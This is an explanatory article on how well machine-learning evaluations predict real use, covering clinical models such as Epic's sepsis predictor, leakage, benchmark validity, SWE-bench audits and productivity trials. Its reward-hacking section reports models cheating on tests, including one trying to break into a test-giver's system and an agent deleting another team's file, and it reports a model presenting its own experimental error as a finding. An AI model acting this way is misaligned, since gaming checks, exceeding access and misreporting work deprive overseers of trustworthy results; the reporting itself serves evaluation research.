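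In a 2021 review, Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies of models that used X-rays or CT scans to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. They found that none of the models were ready for clinical use, because of flawed methods or biased data. Some teams had used X-rays of children as uninfected cases, so their models could have learned to tell children from adults.

### Equally accurate models

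Training can also produce several models that do equally well on the test but rely on different patterns. For example, one model might diagnose pneumonia from fluid in the lungs and another from the use of a portable scanner, and both might be 90% accurate at the hospital where they were tested. At a second hospital, which uses portable scanners for everyone, the first model may still be 90% accurate, but the second will diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

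In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour and colleagues call this problem *underspecification*. They trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random numbers used in training. The resulting models scored nearly the same on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on altered photographs and, for models that detect eye disease, on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

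To choose between the two pneumonia models, a developer needs cases in which the two patterns lead to different predictions, such as healthy patients X-rayed with a portable scanner. More test cases from the first hospital would not help with this choice.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a model's training or testing uses information that would not be available in real use. For example, a model that predicts high blood pressure will look very accurate if its inputs include prescriptions for blood pressure drugs. It would be useless for finding undiagnosed patients, because they have not been prescribed those drugs.

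Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They divide the errors into three groups:

1. The test data influence the training. The same patient may appear in both sets, or researchers may choose the inputs after looking at all the data.
2. An input reveals the answer, like the blood pressure drugs.
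3. The test cases differ from those the claim is about. A model meant to forecast the future may, for instance, have trained on data from after the events in its test.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reanalyzed studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. One error was filling in missing values using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression.

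By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, and they and other researchers had published a checklist for avoiding such errors. The list does not show how common leakage is, since it covers only fields where someone looked for it and reported what they found.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, built its first sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model regularly scores each patient from 0 to 100, and each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

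*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Across about 38,500 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's cut-off of 6, it flagged 18% of patients, with a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

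Much of the gap between the two AUCs probably comes from the label. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics (Malcom, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the team's leaders, said Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise, though its analysis wasn't wrong.

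Epic's sepsis model caught about 21% of the sepsis patients who did not get timely antibiotics, not 7% as several news reports said. The researchers counted treatment as timely if a patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterward (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model flagged 183 patients who did not get timely antibiotics, which is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. It failed to flag 1,709 others, and about 40% of them, or some 680, also went without timely treatment, so it caught 183 of about 860. It flagged roughly 6,900 hospitalizations in total, or 38 for each of the 183.

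Epic replied that the study had used a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to flag many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It added, reasonably, that the model could have helped the 183 patients (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). But the study's cut-off of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and changing it would not improve the AUC, which takes every cut-off into account. A higher cut-off would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67%.

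In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then tested whether the model was detecting sepsis or the doctors' response to it. The first version's inputs included antibiotics, and in 85% of sepsis cases doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The researchers evaluated the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations, using the scores it gave up to each of three points in a stay.

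| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing before doctors acted. Leakage explains only part of the drop in the last row, because earlier predictions are also based on less information. The score of a simple model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, over the same two rows.

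Results elsewhere varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% in Houston and a median warning time of zero minutes. A meta-analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic pointed out that most of these studies examined its older models.

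### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new sepsis model that hospitals can retrain on their own records. It predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires signs of infection and organ failure. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The table uses the cut-off at which the model found 60% of cases in each system.

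| Health system | Share with sepsis | AUC | Cut-off | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

For the same patients, the first version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version was better at every site and roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The cut-offs also differed so much between sites that Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's.

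These results leave out some of the hardest cases. The model cannot give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before a count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

The new model also relies less on doctors' actions. At the four health systems, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 for scores calculated before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found little or no decline in AUC when they excluded scores calculated after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores calculated before the first test for lactic acid, another sign that a doctor suspects sepsis.

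Dutta and colleagues found that the same scores for the same patients had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. This range is almost as wide as the range across the four health systems.

The Sepsis-3 label also misses patients whose sepsis nobody treats, because in practice researchers identify infections from orders for cultures and antibiotics. It may date sepsis too late as well. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Emory, the model's median warning came 1.9 hours before that onset. Eight cases are few, but they suggest that an alert can precede the Sepsis-3 onset and still come after clinicians would have started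 antibiotics.

As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new model, but more than 100 health care organizations still used the original.

### Workflow

An accurate model can fail because it does not fit the way people work. Google developed a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, and in earlier tests it was about as accurate as specialists. Beede and colleagues observed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses there often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade.

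Rejecting a blurred image is sensible, but the study's rules then required the nurse to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere. Some patients faced a long trip even though the nurse saw nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also caused delays. The team later changed the rules so that specialists reviewed rejected images before anyone had to travel.

A later study led by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk covered 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases and specialists detected 85%, with almost the same specificity. So the system could be accurate outside the laboratory, despite the early trouble in the clinics.

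How well a model appears to work can also depend on whether the evaluation matches the way staff receive alerts. Most of the sepsis figures above use only each patient's highest score, but clinicians receive alerts throughout a stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. With one score per patient, the second version of Epic's model had an AUC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the figures fell to 0.62 and 4%.

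The higher AUC is partly an artifact. For patients who developed sepsis, the first method used only the eight hours before onset, so it ignored earlier false alarms. For everyone else it used the whole stay, but these stays were usually short and left little time for a false alarm. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. The version they tested had not been retrained locally. Wong and colleagues evaluated each score from retrained models separately and found a higher AUC, between 0.75 and 0.86, for sepsis within the next 4 or 12 hours. But only 2% to 5% of the scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within those times, so retraining did not solve the false alarm problem.

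A weak model can also be useful in a good workflow. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, ran the first version of Epic's sepsis model silently in its emergency department for nine months before using it. Alerts came before antibiotics in only 53.6% of cases (slides from the Ohio Hospital Association, 2024). The hospital then ran a randomized study of 598 patients. Those whose care teams could see the alerts received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, versus 3.0 hours for the others (Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, 2021).

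In *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech*, the study's leader, Tarabichi, gives much of the credit to notifying pharmacists and calls the model "merely the tool" that brought the team together. An alert can speed up treatment even if a doctor already suspects sepsis, because someone still has to order, prepare and give the drug. An AUC would not measure this benefit, and a hospital that installed the same model without involving its pharmacists might not get it.

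### When test results carry over

Models can lose accuracy on new data and still rank in much the same order. ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A model that was 1 point better on the old test was about 1.1 points better on the new one.

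The newest models did not lose the most accuracy on the new photographs, which is evidence against the suspicion that years of competition on the old photographs had produced models that did well only on those. Recht and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. When they chose photographs whose labels more people had agreed on, most or all of the drop disappeared.

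*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) traced much of the drop to measurement error. The replication team had tried to match the old and new photographs by how often people agreed with the label. But only a few people judged each photograph, so some had high agreement partly by luck and were harder than they seemed. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

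The ImageNet result supports using a test to choose between models when the new setting closely resembles the old one. A hospital can't use it to predict how accurate the chosen model will be or to decide what cut-off to use. The new photographs came from the same website as the old ones, with the same categories and a similar labeling process, so the result doesn't show that rankings will hold after a larger change. A COVID-19 model that recognized which hospital an X-ray came from could have ranked first on its original test and last at a new hospital.

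## What do language-model benchmarks measure?

Most people can tell at a glance whether an ImageNet photograph shows a dog, but it is harder to check whether a language model, a program that generates text and computer code, can "reason". Developers turn a word like "reason" into a score in several steps, and validity can fail at each one. The table uses GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems, as an example.

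| Step | In GSM8K | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Define the construct | Mathematical reasoning in several steps | People mean different things by "reasoning". |
| Choose the items | Newly written word problems that need only basic arithmetic | The problems also test reading, and they leave out harder kinds of reasoning. |
| Set a scoring rule | The final answer must match the correct one exactly | A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, or lose a point for writing 0.75 as 3/4. |
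| Make a claim | Models with higher scores reason better | The result may hold only for problems like these. |

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school math, but want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning. They also think that *contamination*, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, has probably raised GSM8K scores over time. One sign is that models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. (New questions can also turn out slightly harder, as happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test.)

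Even partial contamination can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's problems without having seen them. If a fifth of the benchmark's problems were in its training data and it gets 95% of those right, it will score 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59% instead of 50%.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such problems are, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened out irrelevant papers, leaving 522. When its decisions on 50 papers were checked against human ones, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 84%. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept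 the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

One expert answered a standard set of questions about each paper, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into categories. The team reviewed 46 papers twice, and agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.52), so the shares below are approximate.

| Feature of the benchmark | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
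| No definition of the construct | 22% |
| A definition that people dispute | 37% |
| Items chosen only because they were easy to get | 12% |
| Items chosen partly for that reason | 27% |
| Scoring at least partly by exact match | 81% |
| No uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 84% |
| No evidence of construct validity | 47% |

People don't agree on how to define some constructs, such as harmlessness, so using a disputed definition isn't necessarily a mistake. Choosing questions because they are convenient is a more avoidable problem. For example, some developers reuse questions from AIME, an American math competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

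Leaving out statistical tests makes small leads look meaningful. Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 problems (80%) and model B solves 385 (77%). If A solved 45 problems that B missed, and B solved 30 that A missed, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even between equally good models, but a reader can't work that out from the two percentages alone.

The review ends with eight recommendations:

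1. Define the construct, including what it leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
2. Measure only that construct. If the answers must follow a strict format, test separately whether models can produce the format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, for example by sampling at random from a defined set.
4. When reusing an older dataset, explain its limits and compare results on the old and new versions.
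5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some items secret.
6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Study the errors to see whether models fail for reasons related to the construct.
8. Justify each step from the construct to the final claim.

Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to meet all eight, some of which conflict in practice. For instance, keeping items secret makes it harder for outsiders to check their quality.

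### SWE-bench Verified

The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. One of the most widely used was SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability that OpenAI released in August 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes its rise and retirement.

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with a reported problem that programmers later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. It passes if its code satisfies two sets of hidden tests, one for the repaired behavior and one for behavior that worked before.

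The problems in SWE-bench are real and a computer can check the answers, which seem to be unusual strengths in a measure of programming ability. But programmers had written many of the tests to check one particular fix, so some tests rejected other correct fixes. Some problems were also described too vaguely to solve reliably. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified. Most leading developers later reported their models' scores on this version.

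By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI looked at the 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem report.
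- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the report didn't mention. One report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.
- The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited tasks that a model often failed. But even if the other 418 tasks were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score only 84%, so a leading model at 80.9% had almost no room left to show improvement. The audit was also more likely to find tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because a model tends to pass a lenient test, which would keep the task out of the sample.

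OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, while the whole rise from 74.9% to 80.9% amounted to 30 tasks. In one of the 31, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task's report didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the project's later release notes.

To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem report. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for this, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published. The reproduced details are good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks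 they had seen, but it gives no estimate of how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### The replacement

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same check found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited this benchmark too.

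OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of a coding benchmark. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps, then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

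Some of the faults were familiar, such as overly strict tests and missing requirements. Others were misleading instructions and tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. The engineers chose insufficient test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%.

The best score is hard to reconcile with these counts. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. The engineers counted 482 sound tasks and about 69 whose main fault was that their tests were too lenient, for a total of about 551. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass. It may have guessed the missing requirements from the surrounding code or seen the solutions in training. Some of the tasks may also have been less broken than the engineers thought.

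OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. Such tasks would avoid the mismatch between a problem report and tests written for another purpose, but they wouldn't prevent contamination for long if they became public.

### Passing without doing the task

Even when the tests are sound, an agent may pass them without doing the work, for example by searching the internet for the answer or tampering with the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking* or cheating, whether or not the model "intends" to deceive anyone.

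Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can find a hidden code by breaking into simulated computer systems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to break the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When a setup error made one task impossible, the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system.

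These figures include failed attempts. AISI staff read the transcripts before publishing any capability score, and they believe no undetected cheating has affected their results. Asking the models would not have been enough, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios.

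| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The large differences are probably real, but the small ones may not be. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

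Differences this large could change which model looks more capable. Suppose model A solves 45 of 100 tasks properly and never cheats, while model B solves 40 properly and passes the tests on 12 others by cheating. B will score higher, 52 to 45.

Gray Swan's rates can't be used to correct other benchmarks for inflated scores, though, because Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than fooling a scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using, which is bad behavior but a different construct from an inflated score.

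Cheating is also hard to count. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

The rate of cheating also depends on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. A low rate among agents working alone is therefore weak evidence that the same agents will rarely cheat in a team.

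### What can a score support?

Some researchers think the problem starts with trying to measure general ability. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly contains everything in the world. They argue that a finite collection of tasks can't represent every use of language or vision, and that whoever assembles it has to decide what to leave out. They prefer tests with a specific, stated purpose.

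This is a strong objection to calling a high score proof of general intelligence, but a weaker one to using many different tests as evidence of broad ability. A model that does well on 50 varied tasks will probably do well on a similar 51st, even though the 50 don't cover everything.

Wallach and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about measuring abstract constructs. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, they recommend defining a broad idea precisely before designing a test for it. People can then argue about the definition and the test separately. For example, if two benchmarks for "reasoning" give conflicting results, their developers could find out whether they had defined reasoning differently or whether one had chosen poor questions.

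*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that the evidence a benchmark needs depends on the claim it is used to support. This follows Messick's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. If its tasks are sound, SWE-bench could show that a model can fix reported faults in certain Python projects. A developer who claimed that the model could replace a software engineer would also need evidence about planning, working with colleagues and much else that SWE-bench does not test.

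*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) examines the assumptions needed to draw broader conclusions from benchmark scores. A score by itself measures performance on one dataset under one scoring rule, and any further conclusion depends on assumptions about how the dataset relates to the wider problem. One of the paper's cases is a competition to predict events in the lives of American families. Poor scores there could mean that such events are hard to predict, but only if the data contained the relevant facts and the competitors used good enough methods.

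These positions are mostly compatible. They differ mainly on whether more evidence could ever justify a claim about a general ability, or whether developers should stop making such claims.

### Looking for abilities behind the scores

Psychologists rarely rely on one question to measure a personality trait. They ask many and look for patterns in the answers. Researchers have tried the same approach with benchmarks, using a *latent factor model*, in which a few unobserved abilities explain many scores. With one ability, it is

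score = weight × ability + error specific to that benchmark.

A program estimates the weights from the correlations between scores. If math benchmarks correlate strongly with one another and weakly with history quizzes, they may be measuring a distinct mathematical ability, by the usual standards of convergent and discriminant validity.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews earlier attempts to identify the factors behind models' scores. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they named comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. Ilić and Gignac tried and failed to fit a theory of human intelligence to 591 models, but found that one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores.

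Such a factor might be a general ability, but Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected size. Models with more parameters, the numbers that a developer adjusts in training, tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns therefore built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + whatever size doesn't explain.

It also uses an S-shaped curve to relate abilities to scores, because scores on a multiple-choice test level off near the guessing rate at the bottom and 100% at the top. Kearns fitted this to 4,395 freely available models and 19 kinds of task, including detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects.

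With an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. With the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have removed the dominant factor. The three new factors also still correlated with size.

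Kearns also hid one task at a time and predicted the top fifth of its scores from the other tasks. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that doesn't allow for benchmark-specific errors and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. Scores on other tasks therefore seem to be better predictors than model size. But the difference between the first two methods wasn't statistically significant, and one of the 19 tasks accounts for about 70% of it.

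The sample is also less informative than its size of 4,395 models might suggest. Ilić and Gignac had cut a similar collection from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones, while Kearns kept nearly all of the models in this sample. All 19 tasks come from one benchmark, so the results can't show whether the same factors would appear on other benchmarks.

Factor models can reduce the influence of one bad benchmark, but people still have to decide what each factor means. A factor that raises scores on every reasoning test could be reasoning ability or practice with the kind of question those tests use.

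### Trusting the ranking

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt suggests expecting less of benchmarks, arguing that a ranking can be trustworthy even when the scores are not. The main example is the ImageNet replication.

Rankings of language models are less stable, partly because developers train them on different data. A model trained on thousands of math exercises will do better on a math benchmark than one trained on very few, even if neither has seen any of the benchmark's questions. Hardt and colleagues call this "training on the test task". They propose giving every model the same extra training on the task before testing it. In their experiments, rankings from different benchmarks agreed much more after this training.

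The extra training requires a copy of the model, and companies keep many of the best models on their own computers. The training also shows which model does best after equal preparation, but a company that plans to use a model as its developer supplies it may care more about which one is already better prepared.

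## Do high test scores lead to better results in real use?

A benchmark usually measures what a model does by itself on prepared tasks. In real use, a person decides what to ask, judges the answer and acts on it, so a better score may not lead to better results. The most direct way to find out is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly choose who uses the AI or which tasks they use it for.

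### Software developers

In early 2025, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomized trial with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now about two years old.

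The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. People's own estimates are therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps them, even when they know the work very well.

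An earlier trial at Google found the opposite. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 of the company's engineers on a complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The tools dated from the summer of 2024, so newer technology can't explain the better result. The results may differ because developers who have spent five years on a project already know where to look for a bug and have less to gain from help.

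In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. When METR surveyed the participants, 30% to 50% said they had left out some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

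Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts 30 of them to 2 hours each and makes no difference to the other 70, so it would save 240 of 1,000 hours, or 24%. If the developer submits only the 70, the trial will find no effect. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low because developers left out tasks that AI would have helped with so much.

METR has since piloted a design that avoids this problem. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the pilot covered only one task, and it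 compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

### Code that passes its tests

An open-source project's maintainers decide what goes into its code, and they can reject a fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's automated tests if it is hard to read or breaks something else. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 of its 500 problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

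The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that maintainers also disagree about what good code is. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose fixes were acceptable for 34% of the problems received an adjusted score of 50%.

The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had only stylistic faults, but others didn't solve the original problem or broke other code.

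These figures may exaggerate the gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. Maintainers checked this for 27 problems and found one where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI's audit found many more overly strict tests among the tasks that a model often failed. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a fix after a maintainer's comments. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now over a year old.

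### Research tasks at Epoch AI

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six current models could do its employees' work. It gave them 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short report and planning a study. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

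Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work that scores 65% still fails, because a person has to find and fix the mistakes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A mistake like this can make an experiment worthless even if it meets most of the other requirements.

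In November Epoch tested six newer models, and none met its standard for employees on any task (Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly tied at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. But when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Some of the gap may be due to chance or to Epoch's particular mix of work, since two or three tasks can change the average considerably in a set as small as October's.

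Epoch also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates this task. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to track what models still can't do, but the average then underestimates how much of Epoch's work they can do.

### Medical advice for the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested language models with 1,298 adults in Britain. Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying home to calling an ambulance. The study randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search or their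 own knowledge.

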